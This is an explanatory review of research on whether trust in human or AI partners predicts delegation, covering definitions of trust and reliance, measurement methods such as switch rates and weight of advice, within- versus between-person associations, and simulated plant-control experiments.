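# Does Trust in a Human or AI Partner Predict Delegation to It?

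## Trust, reliance and delegation: the terms and the expected link

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation examine what people expect of machines that work for them and what people do as a result. Researchers have usually assumed that people who trust a partner more will delegate more work to it, whether the partner is an autopilot, an AI agent that books flights or a human colleague. The assumption is plausible, but there are exceptions in everyday life.

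A woman expects her AI assistant to write a good speech for her sister's wedding, but she writes it herself. She has high trust in the assistant but has delegated nothing to it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Respondents who trusted an agent more with a task wanted it to do more of that task, while those who feared losing the fulfilment of doing it themselves wanted it to do less. The survey used written scenarios, so it measured how much respondents wanted to delegate, not how much they actually delegated.

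### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a widely cited definition of trust as the attitude of expecting a partner to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Under this definition, someone who already knows the answer to a sum does not need to trust the calculator that confirms it, because the answer is not uncertain.

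The partner in this definition can be a machine or another person. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that some philosophers object that trust requires good will in the partner, so people can trust only people and merely rely on machines. Lee and See's definition avoids this dispute because a person can expect help from something that has no will.

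*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that research on trust between people more often describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Willingness is closer to action than expectation is, and a few authors define trust as the risky act itself. Under that definition, nobody could test whether trust predicts delegation, because handing over the task would be the trust. Lee and See separate trust from the act with a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

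Reliance means acting on a partner's output or letting the partner act, though usage varies. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls this behaviour "dependence" and uses "reliance" only for the narrower case of a person who acts as if nothing is wrong while an alarm system is silent.

Delegation is the form of reliance in which a person hands over a task or decision before seeing the partner's answer. In adoption, the person sees the answer before accepting it. For example, a person delegates by telling an agent to book a flight, but adopts its answer by asking for a suggestion and then booking that flight. Someone who adopts an answer may have reached the same one alone, so agreement does not necessarily reflect trust. Someone who delegates has no answer to inspect yet, so the decision has to depend more on expecting a good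 one. Published work does not always make this distinction. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses "delegation" for the choice between accepting an AI's output and acting independently, which is adoption as defined here.

People who use agents seem to trust them more to recommend than to act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students working with the AI agent OpenClaw, average trust was highest (3.95) and the wish to approve the agent's work was lowest (2.50) for a task in which the agent only recommended something. When the agent drafted an email, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. The study attributes the gap to discomfort with actions that the students had not sanctioned and could not undo. Delegation can also be partial. Many of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an agent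 to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Several things can stop a trusting person from relying on a partner. Lee and See mention the operator who means to switch on an automatic system but has no time to do so, and the one for whom setting it up costs more effort than it saves. Self-confidence, a person's expectation of doing the task well without the partner, can have the same effect. A skilled driver may think highly of a navigation system and still prefer a route learned over twenty years. (Experiments on plant control made much of this comparison between trust and self-confidence.)

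Social concerns also affect whether people rely on a partner, at least a human one. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about where they went for help with their studies. The students considered teaching staff knowledgeable and reliable but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI systems but used them all the time. One student called AI "terrible at math" but explained that at two in the morning it was the only option. Eight interviews cannot show how common such habits are, and the behavior was self-reported, not observed. The interviews do give a plausible reason for each mismatch between trust and use, and neither reason has much to do with how accurate the students thought the partner was.

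Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, use the phrase "reliance without trust" for cases like the student at two in the morning. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists milder causes: saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do. The mismatch between trust and reliance also occurs when nothing forces people to rely on the system. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

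These cases suggest that trust influences behaviour only under certain conditions. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment in which 88 people carried out a flight task while attending to a signalling system, proposes that the person must face a noticeable choice and that depending on the system must involve some risk. If either condition is missing, we should expect a weak link between trust and behaviour, so finding one is little evidence against the general claim that trust influences behaviour.

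### The expected chain

Trust is expected to influence delegation through a sequence of steps. For example, a plant operator may be able to run a pump by hand or use an automatic controller. The operator sees how well the controller performs, may also learn how it works and what its designers meant it for, and forms beliefs about it. The operator's trust in the controller is based on these beliefs. Trust then combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching to produce an intention to use the controller or run the pump by hand. The operator acts on that intention if time and circumstances permit. The outcome provides new evidence about the controller, and the operator's trust changes again.

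Lee and See stress that trust and delegation form a loop, in which each affects the other. An operator who distrusts a controller leaves it off, sees none of its work and so has no reason to start trusting it, even after an engineer has repaired it. This problem is worst for machines that carry out actions. An operator can still see a display that highlights possible targets while ignoring its advice, but cannot watch a controller run a pump while the controller is off.

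Small initial differences in trust can also grow large. If two operators start with nearly equal trust, one may try the controller, see it work and come to trust it more, while the other stays with manual control and trusts it no more, or even less, over time. Trust also has inertia, so an operator's trust at any moment partly reflects how the controller behaved earlier. The largest drop in trust comes immediately after a fault, and the remaining effect fades over time.

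Because outcomes feed back into trust, a correlation between trust and delegation does not show which came first. Patton recalls the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust machines because they depend on them and want that dependence to be justified. A study that measures trust and delegation only once, at the end of a session, cannot distinguish this from trust leading to delegation.

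### Trust calibration, and why one overall level is not enough

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a partner and how well the partner performs. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the partner can do, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. They give examples of harm from both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

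The corresponding faults of behaviour are over-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis define as accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance, which they define as rejecting correct advice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that good calibration includes knowing one's own abilities, since a delegator can always consider doing the task alone.

A person who correctly judges their own and their partner's overall accuracy may still not know which cases to delegate. Suppose the person is right on 75% of both routine and unusual cases, while the partner is right on 90% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, both have an overall accuracy of 75%.

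| What the person delegates | Correct on routine cases | Correct on unusual cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Everything | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Routine cases only | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Unusual cases only | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Someone who knows only the two overall figures has no basis for choosing among these policies, although the best beats the worst by 15 percentage points. Under each of the last two policies, the person delegates half of all cases, so a researcher who recorded only the amount of delegation could not tell the good delegator from the bad one. An overall trust rating would not help predict which cases the person delegates either.

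The person needs trust that varies with the kind of work, which Lee and See call functional specificity. People's trust does vary this way to some extent. In the plant experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. People distinguish less clearly between the functions of a single AI system that does many things. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants who ended one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate, though its accuracy on the earlier task was a poor guide to its accuracy on the later one.

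### Three meanings of "trust predicts delegation"

"Trust predicts delegation" can mean that people who trust a partner more than others do also delegate more than others do (a between-person association). It can also mean that the same person delegates more at times when they trust more (a within-person association). Or it can mean that average trust and average delegation move together across experimental conditions that differ in something the experimenter changes, such as the partner's reliability.

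Whether trust predicts a person's delegation from day to day is logically separate from whether it predicts differences in delegation between people. For example, two operators might rate their trust every morning on a ten-point scale, one giving ratings between 2 and 5 and the other between 6 and 9. Each delegates 30% of the work on days when trust is low by that operator's own standard, and 70% on days when it is high. Trust then predicts each operator's daily delegation very well, but it doesn't predict which operator delegates more, because their average delegation is the same even though their average trust differs by four points.

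Research on automation shows a similar divergence. Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation. The weighted average was about 0.15, so trust accounted for roughly 2% of the variance in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from an experiment with six participants. Most of the correlations concerned people who followed or ignored a system's signals and recommendations, so they are only indirect evidence about delegation. Lee and See cite a time-series analysis that explained much more of the variance, between 60% and 86%, in how operators' reliance changed over time in a simulated plant. Some of that fit comes from the persistence of the operators' habits, so it overstates what trust alone explains.

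*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. This fits the expected chain, in which reliability increases trust and trust increases dependence, but higher reliability might also increase dependence in ways that don't involve trust.

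The measured link between trust and reliance also depends on how researchers pool their data. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped interactions with an AI adviser by the user's last reported trust level, then calculated how often users in each group switched to the AI's answer. Trust level and switching rate had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.95. Each group's rate averages over many people and moments, which removes most of the individual variation and mixes differences between people with changes within each person. The correlation across individuals could therefore be much weaker.

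The distinction determines what people who design or oversee AI systems can learn from a trust survey. If the between-person association is as weak as Patton's average, a hospital will learn little about which doctors delegate too much to a diagnostic system by asking who trusts it most. It would have to look at which cases they delegate and how those cases turn out. A month-to-month drop in one doctor's trust ratings might still be informative about that doctor. Efforts to change behaviour by changing trust may also fail. Pal and colleagues warn that better accuracy or clearer explanations may not change students' use of AI if they turn to it mainly because it is available at any hour and does not judge them.

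## How trust and delegation are measured over repeated decisions

To find out whether a person delegates more when their trust is high, researchers have to record both trust and delegation many times. They usually use a task made up of dozens of short decisions. A partner helps with each one, and the participant regularly reports how much they trust the partner.

### One task from start to finish

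Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ran an experiment of this kind with 75 adults. Each participant looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. A memory test of 40 trials followed. On each trial the screen showed two pictures, one of which the participant had seen before, and the trial went as follows:

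1. The participant picked the picture they remembered.
2. They marked their confidence on a line running from complete guessing to complete certainty.
3. The screen showed which picture an image-recognition algorithm suggested.
4. The participant made a final choice, either keeping their first answer or switching.
5. The screen told them whether the final choice was correct. With only two pictures to choose from, this also revealed whether the algorithm had been right.
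6. They marked their trust in the algorithm on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100.

The algorithm was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often. They earned a bonus of $1 to $5 for good performance, so following bad advice could cost them a little money. The experiment measured whether participants adopted the algorithm's advice. In a delegation version, they would have to choose before step 3 whether to hand over the trial.

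Yang and colleagues measured changes in trust by subtracting each rating from the next, which gave 39 changes per person. The table shows the average change for each combination of answers.

| First answer | Algorithm's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
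| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

(In the two missing combinations, the participant abandoned an answer that the algorithm agreed with. Hardly anyone did this.)

Good advice from the algorithm raised trust by one or two points, and bad advice lowered it by about four. Good advice raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong than when they had been right all along. Bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant gave up a right answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it. The algorithm made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so reliance seems to have influenced trust.

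### Ratings as a running average

Much of this pattern would appear if people simply kept a running average of how often the partner had been right. Psychologists describe one such average with the delta rule:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 100 if the partner was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each outcome moves the belief. Suppose someone's belief is 75 and their learning rate is 0.06. A correct answer raises the belief by 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 points, and a wrong answer lowers it by 0.06 × 75 = 4.5 points.

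These numbers are close to the averages in the table, though the rule gives successes and failures the same weight. Yang and colleagues concluded, as earlier experimenters had, that failures affect trust more strongly than successes, but a running average produces the same imbalance whenever the rating is well above 50, because a failure is then further from what the person expects. Testing a partner that was usually wrong would help to distinguish the two explanations, because once ratings fell below 50, a running average would rise more after a success than it fell after a failure. The rule can't account for the effect of the participant's own answers, however, so the ratings reflect more than the partner's performance.

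Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several models of this kind in three experiments where students classified ships with automated advice. In most conditions the accuracy of the advice changed without warning. In one, it fell from 90% to 30% and later recovered. The students' estimates moved towards the true accuracy with a lag, and the most recent outcome affected them strongly. An earlier model that gave every past outcome equal weight had described some people well, but others changed their estimates faster than it predicted. A plain average of past outcomes is therefore a reasonable first approximation of people's estimates, but recent outcomes usually count for more.

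Some people may also learn in jumps, keeping the same estimate until it seems clearly wrong and then changing it sharply. If twenty people each make one jump at different times, their average will look like gradual learning, even though none of them learned gradually. Strickland and colleagues therefore fitted their models to each person separately.

### Ratings, questionnaires and stated beliefs

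A one-item rating takes seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every trial, but a single question may miss part of what trust involves. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add that researchers, especially those new to the field, often write their own questions without testing them, which makes results hard to compare.

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity". Twelve statements are too many to answer after every decision, so researchers usually give the questionnaire at the end of a task. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore tested a version with three statements. One is "I can trust the AI assistant", and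 the other two concern its reliability and the person's confidence in it. On both the full and short versions, people reported lower trust when the researchers described an assistant that performed badly or acted unfairly.

Different measures of trust can give quite different scores for the same people at nearly the same time. Yang and colleagues gave participants two questionnaires after the last trial, the Jian scale and an older one by Muir and Moray, with questions such as how far they could "count on" the aid to do its job.

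| Algorithm's accuracy | Last one-item rating | Jian scale | Muir and Moray scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three scores rise with accuracy, so we could use any of them to tell whether one group trusted its algorithm more than another group did. But none of them has a natural unit, so we can't compare them directly with accuracy. The group whose algorithm was 80% accurate gave it 74 points on one instrument and 54 on another, and subtracting either number from 80 wouldn't tell us whether the group trusted it too little.

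Stated beliefs about accuracy don't have this problem. Strickland and colleagues asked students, "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?", and the students answered on a scale from 0 to 100%. A student who answers 60% about a system that is right 80% of the time has underestimated it by 20 percentage points, so stated beliefs are well suited to studying trust calibration. But they are narrower than trust. A patient might believe that a diagnostic system is right 95% of the time and still not expect it to help with a rare disease.

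Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the whole Jian scale into a single score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue that trust and distrust are separate and that researchers should measure both. Someone who has never used a system may have little of either. McGrath and colleagues also found that the statements fell into two groups, roughly those about confidence and those about suspicion. However, they note that the statements about suspicion are worded in the opposite direction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read could produce the same two groups.

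Newer trust scales also have problems, because some of their statements don't measure whether people expect good work from a partner. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used eight statements adapted from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues, including ones about whether the system could outperform a novice, whether the participant liked using it, and whether it worked slowly. An accurate system would therefore score lower on trust if it was slow. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) included the statement "I am inclined to delegate decisions to this system when explanations are provided". If people who agree with it go on to delegate more, we learn more about whether people act on their stated inclinations than about whether expecting good work from a partner leads them to delegate to it.

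### Testing questionnaires against behaviour

McGrath and colleagues asked 270 people to read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app and then fill in the Jian scale. In each case, a statistical model that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variance in how strongly people intended to use the system. But participants reported those intentions moments later, by rating statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", and never had to act on any advice. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against real behaviour.

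*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 385 adults in the UK. Each participant read one description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment in the next few days and waiting at home. They then read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in several questionnaires. The new scale contained statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" and "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

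The AI's advice differed from the first choice of 146 participants, so they could switch to the AI's choice. Kopka and colleagues calculated how strongly each questionnaire correlated with switching.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust statements in the new scale | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
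| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance, far less than the 70% for intentions. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between intending and acting. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat intentions as a substitute for behaviour.

Kopka and colleagues suggest that their scale did best because it concerned a specific piece of health advice. That may be right, though the confidence intervals for the new scale and the Jian scale overlap considerably. The new scale's statements also come close to describing the behaviour itself. The researchers generated them with a language model prompted to treat trust as a "willingness to follow health advice from an AI". Participants answered after making their final choice, so some may have reported feeling comfortable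 with the advice because they had just taken it.

These features probably raised the correlation, but giving each participant only one chance to switch lowered it, because a single yes-or-no choice is a poor measure of how readily someone takes advice in general. A study that recorded 40 choices per person might find a stronger correlation.

Researchers can also ask people how they rely on AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a questionnaire that sorts students' use of AI into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative kinds, and it recommends keeping these scores separate from trust scores. Trust and reliance questionnaires may correlate partly because the same people answered both in the same frame of mind, a problem that behavioural measures avoid.

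### Counting delegation and adoption

The delegation rate is the simplest behavioural measure:

delegation rate = tasks handed over ÷ tasks the person could have handed over

If Ana can give each of 40 tasks to an AI agent before seeing its answer, and gives it 14, her delegation rate is 14 ÷ 40 = 35%. But if the agent was unavailable for 10 of the tasks she did herself, those 10 are excluded and the rate is 14 ÷ 30, or about 47%. Including them would make Ana look more reluctant to delegate than she was.

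Researchers who study adoption often use the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the partner's ÷ answers given with the partner's advice

The trouble with this measure is that people can agree with a partner without being influenced by it. The switch rate avoids the problem by counting only the cases in which the person first disagreed:

switch rate = changes to the partner's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the partner's

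Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 40 questions, see an AI's answers and then answer again.

| | First answer matched the AI's | First answer differed | Switched to the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 | 12 | 3 | 31 ÷ 40 = 77.5% | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% |

Ana has the higher agreement rate, but Ben switches twice as often. If Ana had ignored the AI, she would still have agreed with it 70% of the time. A researcher testing whether trust predicts adoption could get opposite answers from these two people, depending on the measure.

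To calculate a switch rate, researchers must first collect the answer a person would have given alone. Most do, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in more than one step. However, the procedure discards every case in which the person and the partner initially agreed, which is why Kopka and colleagues could use fewer than half of their participants. It also makes people commit to an answer, which they may then be reluctant to give up.

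When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the partner. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (partner's answer − first answer)

If Ben guesses that 40% of the dots on a screen are orange, the AI says 60% and he changes his answer to 50%, the weight he gives the AI's answer is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if he kept his first answer and 1 if he adopted the AI's. The measure becomes unreliable when the two answers are close together. If Ben says 40%, the AI says 41% and he accidentally enters 43% as his final answer, the weight is 3. If both say 40%, the formula divides by zero.

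The average weight people give to advice can also hide differences in how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that studies of advice typically find a mean weight of about 0.3. One person could reach this average by moving 30% of the way toward the advice on every question, and another by ignoring the advice on 70% of questions and adopting it in full on the rest. Only the second person's behaviour resembles deciding, on each question, whether to rely on the partner.

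Love and colleagues gave 89 people many estimates of the colours in a pattern of orange and blue dots, so that they could study each person separately. Some people gave more weight to advice that was far from their own estimate, and others gave it less. Most commonly, though, people took a simple average of their estimate and the machine's, however far apart the two were. (This averaging combines two answers to one question. It is a different process from the running average of past outcomes that trust ratings resemble.)

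### Why behaviour needs its own name

Love and colleagues call a person's movement towards the machine's answer a measure of trust. Other researchers call accepting advice "demonstrated trust". Kohn and colleagues object that researchers often confuse trust with trusting behaviour, which results from trust but also from perceived risk and other things.

If we define trust as the switch rate, we assume from the start that trust predicts switching, and we rule out other explanations. Ana may switch less than Ben because she thinks less of the AI, but she may equally have a better memory and know it. We can't tell which from her switch rate. Economists face the same difficulty when they treat the amount a player sends in a trust game as that player's trust.

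Love and colleagues justify their focus on behaviour by arguing that a radiographer's diagnosis matters more to the patient than the radiographer's opinion of the software. This is a good reason to record behaviour, but researchers can do so without calling it trust. Love and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's reported trust did not match their use of a machine, including one in which the researchers called this mismatch the "trust reliance paradox". Those researchers could detect it only because they had measured trust and use separately.

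### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

Someone who has just told an experimenter that they trust an AI might follow its advice to be consistent. Psychologists call this kind of influence the question-behaviour effect. If the effect were strong, repeatedly asking people to rate their trust would create some of the link between trust and delegation that researchers are trying to measure.

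Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering questions about trust affects people's decisions. In their study, 149 people judged patterns of shapes with an AI's help. Some answered a trust questionnaire before the first block of decisions and others only before the second, and the questionnaire was either short or long. Neither its timing nor its length had a detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI. This is reassuring for studies that use one questionnaire, but less informative about experiments like Yang and colleagues', in which people rated their trust 40 times. With 149 people divided into four groups, the study could also have missed a small effect.

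Schrills and colleagues also found notably low correlations between trust and agreement. Using agreement as the measure may partly explain this, since people sometimes agree with an AI whose advice made no difference to them. But participants' rate of agreement matched the reliability figure the experimenters gave them for the AI, so the measure could detect at least one influence on behaviour.

Another way to avoid interrupting people is to let them report trust whenever they like. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people watched a robot put objects away and could move a trust slider at any time. The robot made four attempts in each trial, and most people waited until the last one before moving the slider. They may have wanted to see more evidence first, but as a result the slider recorded little about their trust during the first three attempts.

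### Which came first

In Yang and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust after they had made their choice and learned the result. These ratings can't show that trust caused the choice, because the choice and its result may have changed the ratings.

Suppose Carla tosses a coin each day to decide whether to give that day's travel booking to an AI agent. On days when she delegates, she sees the agent's work, which is usually good, and rates her trust at 70 that evening. On other days she sees none of its work, and her rating falls back to 60. Her evening ratings will be higher on days when she delegated, even though her trust had no effect on whether she delegated.

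The same timing can also hide a real effect. Suppose Carla stops tossing the coin. On Monday her trust is 70, so she delegates, but the agent books the wrong flight and her rating drops to 50. On Tuesday she books the flight herself because of that mistake, and her rating stays at 50. If we match each decision with that evening's rating, both decisions are paired with a 50, so trust seems to make no difference.

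Researchers can deal with both problems by matching each decision with the last rating before it, called a lagged rating. With this matching, Carla delegated when her trust was 70 and declined when it was 50. In the coin-tossing case, the previous evening's rating would have no systematic relation to the toss, which is the correct result. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, researchers would match the rating from trial 10 with the choice on trial 11.

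Lagged ratings can predict delegation even when trust doesn't cause it. Suppose Carla delegates out of habit, several days at a time. Each day's delegation raises her rating and also makes her more likely to delegate the next day, so the lagged rating will predict her behaviour even if trust plays no part in her decisions. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the previous decision in their statistical model. Trust also persists from one moment to the next. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes an early model by Lee and Moray that calculated trust at each moment from trust a moment before, task performance and any machine faults.

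A recent success might also raise Carla's trust and, separately, remind her that the agent exists. To rule out such common causes, an experimenter would have to change trust while keeping the partner's performance the same, for instance by describing one partner as more reliable than another. Even this would not be conclusive, because a description can affect behaviour directly. Schrills and colleagues' participants adjusted their agreement to the reliability they had been told about, but their reported trust poorly predicted how much they agreed.

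### When the two associations point in opposite directions

Even well-timed ratings can mislead if researchers mix differences between people with changes within each person. In the following example, three people rate their trust on a ten-point scale before each of three days of work.

| Person | Low-trust day | Average day | High-trust day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trust 2, delegates 60% | Trust 3, delegates 70% | Trust 4, delegates 80% |
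| B | Trust 3, delegates 50% | Trust 4, delegates 60% | Trust 5, delegates 70% |
| C | Trust 4, delegates 40% | Trust 5, delegates 50% | Trust 6, delegates 60% |

Each person delegates 10 percentage points more for every extra point of trust, so the within-person association is positive. But the between-person association is negative, because person A has the lowest average trust and delegates the most, while person C has the highest and delegates the least. This could happen if C were the most skilled of the three, since C might then think highly of the partner but even more highly of C's own work.

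If we pool all nine days and ignore which person each day came from, the correlation is exactly zero because the two associations cancel out. We would conclude that trust is unrelated to delegation, even though it perfectly predicts each person's daily behaviour.

The remedy is to split each rating into the person's average and that day's departure from it, and to estimate a separate effect for each part. For these three people, the result is:

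percentage delegated = 60 − 10 × (person's average trust − 4) + 10 × (today's trust − person's average trust)

On a high-trust day, for instance, person C delegates 60 − 10 × (5 − 4) + 10 × (6 − 5) = 60%, as in the table.

More trials per person help to estimate the within-person effect, but a precise estimate of the between-person effect depends mainly on the number of people. Yang and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings from 75 people, which gave only 75 averages to compare between people. With a sample of that size, a between-person correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, well above the average of 0.15 that Patton found in published work on automation.

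## Experiments with automated machinery and driving

The expectation that people delegate more to automation they trust comes largely from laboratory experiments in the 1990s, in which people ran a simulated milk-pasteurisation plant. The flow of milk had to match the supply of heat so that the milk got hot enough to kill bacteria but didn't spoil. Operators could control the equipment by hand or delegate that work to automatic controllers.

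### Simulated plants

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two of these experiments, with six operators in each. The operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changed over many trials, with some faults that were brief and others that continued from one trial to the next. Operators repeatedly answered four questions, which Patton later reused: how far they could predict the system's behaviour, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope in future, and how much they trusted it overall. Each fault affected their trust over several trials, showing the inertia described earlier.

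*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with the plant. The second produced the time-series model mentioned earlier, which used trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias to explain 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. The third, with different faults, gave a similar result. In the fourth, operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it.

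Lee and See conclude from the early research that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. But the plant experiments support this much better for changes over time than for differences between people. Patton collected the correlations from these experiments between operators' trust and their use of automatic control.

| Experiment | Operators | Correlation between trust and use, across people |
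|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray, first experiment | 6 | −0.16 |
| Muir and Moray, second experiment | 6 | 0.71 |
| Lee and Moray (1992), three correlations | 18 | −0.23, −0.18 and −0.17 |

Four of the five correlations are negative, but all are imprecise. A correlation of 0.71 among six people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1, and a correlation of −0.2 among 18 people is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.3. These samples were far too small to show whether more trusting operators delegate more.

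In 2021, Jieun Lee and colleagues repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the result as a failure in its entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*. The studies differed mainly on what trust consists of. In the replication, how dependable the automation seemed best predicted overall trust, whereas Muir and Moray had emphasised faith in it. The undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. Neither difference shows whether trust predicted use, so the failed replication is weak evidence against that link.

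### Comparing trust with self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed that operators compare their trust in the controller with their confidence in doing the job by hand. In its simplest form, the rule is:

- if trust is higher than self-confidence, hand the task over
- if self-confidence is higher than trust, keep it

Suppose two operators rate both on a ten-point scale.

| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust − self-confidence | Decision |
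|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 7 | 8 | −1 | Keeps control |
| Eli | 5 | 3 | +2 | Hands over |

Dana trusts the controller more than Eli does but delegates less. A researcher who measured only trust would have expected the opposite. The rule also explains how delegation can change while trust stays the same. If Dana makes several mistakes and her self-confidence falls to 5, she will hand the task over.

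Trust and self-confidence can change separately because different events affect them. Patton cites a 2000 experiment by Moray and colleagues in which the automation's reliability affected operators' trust but not their self-confidence.

Lee and Moray's 1994 model turns the rule into a prediction about how much of the time an operator will use automatic control. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation, which in words is:

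automatic control now = *a* × automatic control last time + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + random variation

The number *a* sets how strongly people stick to what they did before, and *b* sets how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence. The personal bias is an operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control.

Suppose that in the equation *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 5 percentage points. Two operators, Farah and Greg, are biased towards automatic control, Farah by 30 points and Greg by 5. At first, each trusts the controller 2 points more than their own skill. A fault then lowers each operator's trust in the controller by 2 points, and trust stays at that level.

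| Trial | Trust − self-confidence | Farah's use of automatic control | Greg's use of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 2 | 80% | 30% |
| First trial with lower trust | 0 | 70% | 20% |
| Second | 0 | 65% | 15% |
| Third | 0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |

On the first trial after the fault, for example, Farah's use of automatic control is 0.5 × 80 + 5 × 0 + 30 = 70%. Both operators respond to the loss of trust in the same way, over several trials. Farah's use stays 50 percentage points higher than Greg's throughout, although their trust and self-confidence are identical.

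A model like this can therefore fit the data very well even when trust does not predict who delegates most, because the personal bias accounts for those differences. This helps to reconcile Lee's high percentages with the negative correlations across people. In Lee's third experiment, the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

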